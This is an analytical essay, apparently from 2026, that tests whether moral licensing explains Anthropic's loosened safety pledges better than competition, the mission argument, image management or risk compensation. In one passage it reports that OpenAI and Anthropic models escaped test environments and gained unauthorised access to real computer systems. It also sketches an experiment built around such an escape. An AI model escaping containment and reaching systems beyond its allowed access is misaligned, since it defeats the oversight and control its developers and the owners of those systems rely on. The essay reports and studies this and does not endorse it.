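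The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is easier to support than the charge that it did so quietly. The company publicly defended the biggest change, dropping its commitment to pause, at the time.

The Center for AI Safety counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, but that count doesn't show how many supporters Anthropic had lost. Some signatories, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, oppose building superintelligence at any company for now, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want AI to advance faster. Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Anthropic's competitor xAI, also signed, as did the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They may have had very different reasons for agreeing that Anthropic isn't safe.

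The statement didn't stop investors from buying. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, though its value later fell. Investors may have cared more about revenue than safety, so the share price doesn't show whether they believed the signatories.

### Leniency and scrutiny

Anthropic's reputation seems to have helped it attract employees and investors, but it has also given critics a standard to cite against the company, particularly after the policy changes and draft bill of 2026. Because these concern safety itself and many critics see them as clear breaches, Effron and Monin's results would predict little leniency from those critics.

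It is harder to know how the same people would have reacted if a different company had done the same thing. The Associated Press reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A researcher could compare how harshly commentators judged each company, but the comparison would be imperfect because the incidents were not identical and the first announcement would have affected how people read the second.

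An experiment could separate leniency toward a company with a good reputation from the penalty for hypocrisy, as Hornsey and colleagues did with GlobalDress. Some participants would read about a model escaping at a company known for safety, and others would read the same account about a company known only for good products. Half of each group would also learn that the company had promised to prevent such escapes. If participants forgave the company known for safety only when it had made no promise, both leniency and the hypocrisy penalty would be at work.

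### Who speaks, and what they own

The people quoted here chose to speak, so they can't represent the thousands who didn't. Staff who strongly disagree with a company are also more likely to leave or never join. Suppose 20 of 100 employees resign because they think their company is reckless. The approval rate among the remaining 80 would be higher than it was among all 100, even though the company's good record hadn't made any of them more lenient.

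Testimony from staff at a company with no safety reputation would help as a comparison, because people tend to defend their employers. An engineer at an ordinary software company might also say that the company was trying its best.

Employees' shares make their testimony harder to interpret. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity by leaving, and Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Their willingness to lose equity is good evidence that both men meant what they said, but not that they had judged the companies correctly.

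Money can also influence a whole workforce at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. Because so many signed, self-selection is a small problem. But many were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and some may have signed because their colleagues had. Their support is therefore weak evidence of whether Altman's record had made them more lenient.

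In the comments on Carlsmith's post, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that personal wealth hardly affected their own decisions, even when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them.

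The employee had pledged half their shares to charity, but admitted that this didn't remove the bias. Their colleagues had pledged far more money to similar causes, so even an employee with no shares could want Anthropic to succeed for the sake of those donations. Such an employee might excuse a risky release because of the good its profits could do, without feeling that Anthropic's past conduct had earned it any leniency.

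## Whether licensing explains the record better than its rivals

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have measured moral licensing at an AI company. Frimpong's comparison of AI companies didn't measure it. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) tests for it, but among people who use AI. The researchers told users how much energy different models consume, and predicted that those who chose a weaker, more efficient model would then use AI more heavily.

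The case for licensing therefore depends on whether it explains the companies' decisions better than other explanations do. Competition may push every company towards the same choices, whoever runs it. Leaders may sincerely believe that a careful company has to stay at the frontier. Or they may knowingly use a safety reputation to make money.

### Competition and the need for capital

A company that trains frontier models has to spend billions of dollars before it knows how well they will sell. Investors and customers can move to a rival within months, so a leader who keeps turning down money or delaying releases may soon no longer be running a frontier company. On this explanation, the leader's behavior doesn't depend on whether they feel virtuous or guilty.

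Coxon's criticism of both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety reputations differ, fits this explanation. But he is one witness, and both companies have some safety credentials.

Frimpong describes how pressure could weaken safety work without anyone deciding to be careless. Shorter schedules leave less time for checks, ethics teams can advise but can't stop a launch, and responsibility is split among engineering, legal, policy and product staff. If a launch date cuts a tester's time from four weeks to two, the tester may do worse work without feeling entitled to do so.

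Competition explains restraint much less well. If competition alone determined what companies do, Anthropic would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and released Mythos in February. Competition plausibly leaves a company with a popular product room to make some sacrifices, but then it only limits how much the company can give up, and something else determines whether it gives up anything.

### The mission argument step by step

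The mission argument gives a leader a moral reason to compete. Put in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will soon build very powerful AI, whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. The result will be safer if the leading developers are careful.
3. A careful company at the frontier can make other developers safer, by setting an example, influencing laws and doing safety research on the most capable models.
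4. Staying at the frontier takes money, computing power and regular releases.
5. So the careful company should compete, and should accept some risks it would otherwise avoid, as long as they do less harm than its presence prevents.

Some opponents accept part of the third step. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) calls the company's approach deeply flawed but grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

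A company that joins a race can also speed it up, which weakens the first step. Zarkesh (2026) spent almost two years at Anthropic, where he led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he argues that Anthropic accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by giving Chinese developers better models to copy through distillation, and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. If he is right, Anthropic is causing part of the danger that justifies its taking part in the race.

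The last step also needs a limit, because almost any single risk looks smaller than the benefit of having a careful company in the lead. Without a limit, a leader could accept one risk after another and never reach a point where the argument requires stopping. *What could be more topical on the EAF* objects that Anthropic has never made clear how it would decide to halt. The benefit also depends partly on how big the lead is. CA23 thinks Anthropic plans to spend its lead on alignment research once its models become almost too capable to control, and expects that lead to be less than a month.

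### Soares's objection and the reply

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that a careful company might be right to race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than others. But he is confident that if you take on that responsibility, you must also "do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*."

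This objection is that people who make the mission argument should want very badly to be able to stop the race, since they say they race only because they can't stop it. A doctor who has to operate without anaesthetic because the hospital has run out should be trying to get some. If the doctor instead assures the patient's family that the operation is fairly safe, the family may wonder how much the doctor minds the shortage.

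Soares thinks Anthropic's leaders don't act with that urgency. One of his examples is a September 2026 television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei talked instead about what Coxon had meant by resigning, and the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

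Defenders can point to things Anthropic has done to change the circumstances. It helped pass SB 53, and Amodei says in the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces that the company argued for a stronger law than California adopted. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a lot of credit for bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work.

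They can also say that Soares underestimates how much a company's influence depends on continuing to compete. A small company that had stopped training models in 2023 could have called for a slowdown, but legislators and competitors would have had less reason to listen.

That reply is stronger for some kinds of conduct than for others. Anthropic may need revenue and computing power to influence its rivals, but it doesn't need more of either to give a plain answer on television. An unusually frank answer could still lose it support in Washington or frighten investors. Soares would presumably say that someone who believes the danger is real should accept that risk.

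*Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), a blog post, goes further and advises readers to ignore whatever AI companies say about risk. Its author argues that the companies' chief executives signed a warning about extinction in 2023 and then did almost nothing that resembled slowing down. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic's six-week delay. That delay is more than nothing, but it is very little for a danger the companies had publicly acknowledged for three years.

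### Future good and past good

Like moral justification at charities, the mission argument rests on future good, so someone can make it without a good record. An executive with ten years of good deeds, by contrast, could feel licensed by them without believing that their company had any special mission.

New information should affect licensing and the mission argument differently. Suppose Alder, the invented AI company from earlier sections, learns that no competitor has ever copied its safety practices. A chief executive who releases early because of the mission argument should become less willing to do so, since leading does less good than they thought. The news should make little difference to a chief executive who relies on the safety framework as a credential, because the framework still shows that Alder is careful.

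Licensing and the mission argument can overlap. The mission argument works only if the company is more careful than its rivals, and the natural evidence for that is the company's record. If Alder's chief executive treats an old framework as proof that the company will be careful this week, the executive is relying on a moral credential to support a step of the mission argument.

But leaders can also feel more careful than their rivals by thinking worse of them. Zarkesh worries that this happens at Anthropic, where he says a more charitable view of competitors would make the company's own acceleration harder to justify. He says people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work might be harmful, and that he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning only after he left.

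Zarkesh describes something slightly different from licensing. The people in that account feel threatened and defend a belief that protects them, whereas a licensed person feels secure enough to do something doubtful. Both could approve the same release, and both might tell an interviewer that they worked for a careful company.

### Safety reputation as a business asset

According to the image-management explanation, leaders deliberately use a safety reputation that they know is worth more than the safety behind it. They have an obvious motive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that a better reputation for safety probably helps companies attract the best staff and the most customers. Frimpong, drawing on earlier research on ethics-washing, notes that voluntary rules can also reduce the pressure for compulsory ones.

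*The MisAnthropic Statement* makes this charge directly. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, made a similar one when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says the company was abandoning a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks even its first safety policy focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm from existing chatbots. On that view, the policy was an easy credential to earn, since it restricted models that didn't yet exist.

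Coxon's account is evidence against part of this explanation, because he had just resigned in protest and had no reason to flatter his employers. He wrote that the warnings about AI were "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than they did in private. If the warnings were mainly advertising, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in the press. But leaders could believe in the danger and still exaggerate how well their company handles it.

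Image management also can't be tested as an explanation if it covers every sacrifice. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of Anthropic's sacrifices, and Mowshowitz doubts that any of them were nefarious schemes. If a critic calls the Pentagon refusal good publicity but would have called acceptance greed, no decision could contradict the critic's explanation. It is testable only if it rules something out, such as an expensive act of restraint that leaders expected nobody to hear about.

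### When safety work makes more risk worth taking

Another explanation, risk compensation, looks much like licensing but involves no feelings about morality. People may drive faster in a car with better brakes because the same speed has become safer. The online discussion *notes on risk compensation* applies this idea to AI companies and describes a case in which safety work doesn't change the chance of survival, because the company responds by building something more capable.

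A small model shows how that can happen. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability the company chooses, and suppose the chance of catastrophe is C/S. The company values a successful outcome at C, and values both a catastrophe and a world without AI at zero. It then chooses C to maximise:

C × (1 − C/S)

The company's best choice is to aim for capability C = S/2, where S is its safety work, which gives a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. If it doubles its safety work, it also doubles the capability it aims for, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 50 per cent. It is extreme to assume that a world without AI is as bad as a catastrophe, but the company is calculating risk rather than claiming a reward for good conduct.

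Risk compensation requires safety work that lowers risk, or that leaders believe lowers it. But a leader could take moral licence from a framework that everyone knew had changed nothing, or from a gift to a hospital. So a credential that improves a company's self-image without making its models safer would be a good place to look for licensing.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in their predictions about timing, what a company gives up to earn a credential, the audience for a decision, and companies without a safety reputation.

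| | Moral licensing | Competition and capital | Mission argument | Image management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Doubtful choices become more likely after a recent good act | Doubtful choices follow rivals' launches and funding needs | Doubtful choices come when the company might lose its place at the frontier | Good acts come just before the company needs goodwill |
| Cheap and costly credentials | Cheap ones loosen conduct more if sacrifice changes how leaders see themselves, and less if sacrifice earns credit | The company drops the costliest ones first | The company accepts costs that raise standards but keep it at the frontier | The company prefers cheap, visible ones |
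| Private and public decisions | The record loosens mainly public conduct if reputation is the motive, and both kinds if self-image is | Little difference | Little difference | More care in public |
| Companies with few credentials | More cautious than they would be with a good record | The same choices under the same pressure | The same convenient choices for other reasons, but fewer costly ones | Less display of safety, with similar private conduct |

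A founding mission should be a weak source of licence once it is years old. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, by Rotella and colleagues, excluded experimental conditions in which people recalled something good from the distant past, because the theory predicts no licensing there. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, so by 2026 their departure should do little to license worse conduct unless something renews its effect, such as a speech or a new policy.

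The prediction about sacrifice is a problem for licensing because its supporters disagree about whether a good deed that requires more sacrifice gives more or less licence. If sacrifice promotes consistency, as *Paying to Be Nice* (Gneezy, Imas and colleagues, 2012) proposed, publishing a charter would be more likely to lead to laxer conduct later than holding back Mythos would. If good deeds instead build up moral credit, holding back Mythos should give the larger licence. Someone who chose between these accounts after seeing the outcome could make licensing fit either result, so a fair test requires choosing one beforehand.

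### Companies with few safety credentials

Licensing has to explain choices that competition alone does not. If xAI and Meta, which have weaker safety reputations, make the same choices as Anthropic under the same pressure, Anthropic's safety record adds little to the explanation.

The available ratings don't suggest that companies with strong reputations behave worse overall. Longterm Wiki rates the top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, more than two grade points above a lower group of xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, about the difference between a B and a D. Its page *AI Lab Safety Culture* reports that xAI released its Grok 4 model without safety documentation. The same page reports that no company scored above a C+ overall in the winter 2025 ratings by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and that every company got a D or an F for existential safety.

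Such ratings tend to favour companies that publish more, so the uniformly poor marks for existential safety are more informative than the gap between companies. Those marks fit the competition explanation, since companies with very different reputations all fell short on the hardest problem.

Even with a perfect measure of conduct, comparing companies could hide the effect of licensing. The leaders of a company with few safety credentials may have cared less about safety from the start, and someone who feels no discomfort about an early release doesn't need a licence for it. Suppose Anthropic's leaders would delay ten releases in a year without their good record and eight with it, while xAI's leaders would delay two. Licensing would have made Anthropic less careful, but the comparison would still show it delaying four times as many releases as xAI.

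Frimpong's comparison doesn't resolve this, because he chose only companies that claim to promote responsible governance.

### Gulf investment

Competition is a good explanation for Anthropic's decision to seek money from the Gulf, because companies with weaker safety reputations had already done the same. OpenAI took money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, in October 2024. That December, xAI named MGX and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its investors. Amodei told Anthropic's staff about its plans in July 2025.

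If its safety record had made the decision easier, we might expect Anthropic to have moved sooner than its rivals. It moved later, after refusing Saudi money in 2024. Its principles may have delayed it until its need for capital became too great, which fits consistency better than licensing.

The mission argument also fits, since Amodei told his own staff that the company needed the money to stay at the frontier. Image management fits less well, because a leader who cared only about appearances would have had little reason to explain the decision in writing to thousands of people who might leak it.

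This case provides little evidence about licensing. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that licensing played a part. If Anthropic had a 90 per cent chance of seeking the money with licensing at work, and an 80 per cent chance without it, learning that it sought the money should raise the reader's estimate only to about 53 per cent. These percentages are invented, but whenever commercial pressure makes a choice likely anyway, that choice is weak evidence for any other cause.

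### The commitment to pause

Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon, but the order of the two decisions is unknown. Anthropic had also warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might drop the commitment, so it had planned a way out of the commitment before it had most of the good record that could have licensed dropping it.

Under both the competition explanation and the mission argument, a company would give up a promise when keeping it would mean falling behind, and Kaplan gave that reason. Zarkesh describes a similar drift at Anthropic over a longer period. He says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable.

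A steady drift fits moral credentials better than moral credits, which should run out, but competitive pressure would produce the same drift.

Image management does not easily explain this decision, since publicly dropping a well-known safety promise is a poor way to protect a safety reputation. It is a better explanation if the promise had become too burdensome to keep and Anthropic preferred to explain the change before anyone caught it breaking the rule, which would also be the honest thing to do.

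### The draft AI bill

The draft bill comes closest to a private decision. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices. In September, Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown, but the draft contained no provision for one.

Image management predicts this pattern of more caution in public than in private. Anthropic said the ideas about slowing down were so new that it was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. That could be true, since bills take months to write. Mowshowitz thought it was still a very bad sign that the company had offered such a draft as a starting point as late as September.

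Soares's objection is also strongest here, because influencing laws was one of Anthropic's reasons for competing. Someone who accepts the mission argument could answer that passing a modest bill is better than failing to pass a strict one, although a stricter bipartisan bill was already before Congress.

Licensing could also explain Anthropic's draft bill. The congressional staff who read it knew Anthropic as the safety-minded company, and its lobbyists may have expected them to assume that the bill was careful. But companies without that reputation also seek lighter rules. In 2025 Meta started a political fund to support state candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Self-interest would explain Anthropic's draft without licensing, though it would not explain the bill's stronger provisions.

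### How the explanations can act together

A leader may feel several of these influences at once. One way to write the decision is that the leader releases a model early when:

commercial gain + good expected from staying ahead > harm expected + penalty expected from outsiders + personal discomfort

Competition raises the commercial gain, and the mission argument raises the good expected from staying ahead. Risk compensation starts with safety work that lowers the expected harm. A good reputation lowers the penalty from outsiders, whether the leader built it for that purpose or finds it reassuring. Licensing through self-image lowers the leader's own discomfort.

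Suppose Alder and Birch, the rival without a safety framework, both count the harm and outside penalty of an early release as 6 points in total and expect no wider benefit from staying ahead. Alder's chief executive feels 3 points of discomfort about releasing early, and Birch's, who has no good record to ease the discomfort, feels 5. If the commercial gain is 10 points, Alder releases early and Birch waits. If the gain is 20, both release early, and if it is 5, both wait. Moral licensing changes the outcome only when the other considerations are nearly balanced.

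Moral licensing from a safety record is therefore more likely to affect small choices that the company could easily make either way, such as whether to repeat an inconclusive test or how to word a disappointing result, than decisions worth billions of dollars. Outsiders rarely hear about those small choices.

It would be more revealing if one influence changed while the others stayed roughly the same. OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which show how well the models predict text. Companies usually guard these figures closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch that could help the companies agree on a shared way to slow down, though he accepts that OpenAI may also expect such a measure to suit its own position. If Anthropic's leaders compete because they distrust their rivals, evidence that a rival has become more trustworthy should make them more willing to slow down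 with it. If they respond by finding new reasons for distrust, both Zarkesh's account of motivated reasoning and ordinary competition would look more likely as explanations.
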